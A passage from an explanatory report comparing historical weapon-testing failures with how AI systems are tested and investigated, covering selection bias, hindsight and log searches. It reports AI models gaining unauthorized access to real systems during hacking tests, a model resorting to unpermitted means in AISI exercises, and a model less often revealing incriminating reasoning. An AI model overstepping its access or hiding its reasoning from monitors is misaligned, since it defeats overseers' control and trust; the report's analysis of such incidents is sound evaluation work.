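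A large number of test trials can give false confidence if the trials are nearly the same. Shaya notes that radar images of one vehicle from neighboring directions are almost duplicates, so 10,000 images of 40 vehicles amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent trials. Tests on stored images also don't show whether a drone can fly, keep its camera steady or resist jamming, and test flights remain expensive.

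Many AI systems also keep detailed logs, unlike the Patriot of 1991. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records. It followed four incidents in which the company's models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had told the models that they had no internet access, but a wrong setting had connected them to it. (The A400M crash also involved working software with the wrong setup.)

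An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million records for an AI model to review, and the review found no other case as serious as the four incidents. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed one of the four because it left out some tests that also had internet access. Searching all the records is a good way to avoid this mistake, but only if the records have been kept.

An exploding drone destroys its own log, and jamming can stop the drone from sending the log back first. Logs are also a more reliable record of what a system did than of why it did it. Language models produce written reasoning that investigators can read, and AISI found this reasoning crucial. But OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

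### Judging causes from a list of failures

The historical cases are in the record because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often a practice leads to failure. Suppose 16 of 20 failed weapons went into production before their tests ended, but so did 64 of 80 successful ones. The share is 80 percent in both groups, so early production would not explain the failures. GAO's comparison with the rocket launcher is valuable because it includes a success, although only one.

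A failure can still establish that a particular mechanism exists. The calculation of the Patriot's clock error is correct regardless of how the case was chosen, and so is the explanation of how decisions shared between crew and computer can go wrong. But the cases cannot establish which of these mechanisms causes the most failures in weapons generally.

Hindsight also distorts judgment. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, had people read about a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how the war ended judged that outcome more likely than those who were not. Accident investigators also know the outcome, so they may find it hard to imagine how unclear the danger was beforehand.

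Written warnings from before an accident are better evidence, such as the engine makers' 2014 letter about lost data or the tests in which a Patriot mistook an aircraft for a missile, but they are also a selected sample. If engineers raise 100 concerns and five of them lead to accidents, investigators will find an ignored warning behind every accident. A manager reading any one of the 100 would have been right to think it probably would not lead to an accident. Ignoring it may still have been wrong, because the loss of an airliner or a barracks full of soldiers can far outweigh the effort of a repair.

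The AI evidence has the same weakness. AISI built its 100 exercises around an incident that had already happened, and each began after the model had supposedly failed to solve the problem by permitted means. The 60 percent figure for Mythos 5 describes the model's behavior in that situation, not in everyday use. AISI also says it has no evidence on how far its findings extend beyond hacking tasks. The findings are more relevant to an AI agent that plans cyberattacks than to a camera that detects tanks.

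### Whether the old cases mislead

One can reasonably argue that the older cases do more harm than good as a guide to AI. They encourage officials to look for a broken line of code, write a complete specification before work begins, and treat each trial as rare and expensive. None of this suits software that developers retrain every few weeks and can test on thousands of examples. A buyer who applied the Sergeant York's lessons to such software might delay a useful weapon and still miss its faults. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the Air Force, partly supports this view. It concludes that existing test procedures "do not translate directly" to AI and calls for new ones.

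The same study says that traditional and AI testing have much in common, so testers are not starting from scratch. The 2025 National Academies committee expected its general advice on defense software to remain useful as AI advances. A weapon with a trained component still has an autopilot, radios, a crew and a delivery date, so it can fail for the same reasons as older weapons. In April 2026, for example, the drone wingman crashed because of an autopilot fault that engineers would have recognized 40 years ago.

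The critics are most convincing about methods, because the number of trials and the ways to find and repair faults change when software learns from data. They are much less convincing about who should judge the results, because a test with 50,000 trials can still be unrealistic, and the company that designed it can still fail to report this.
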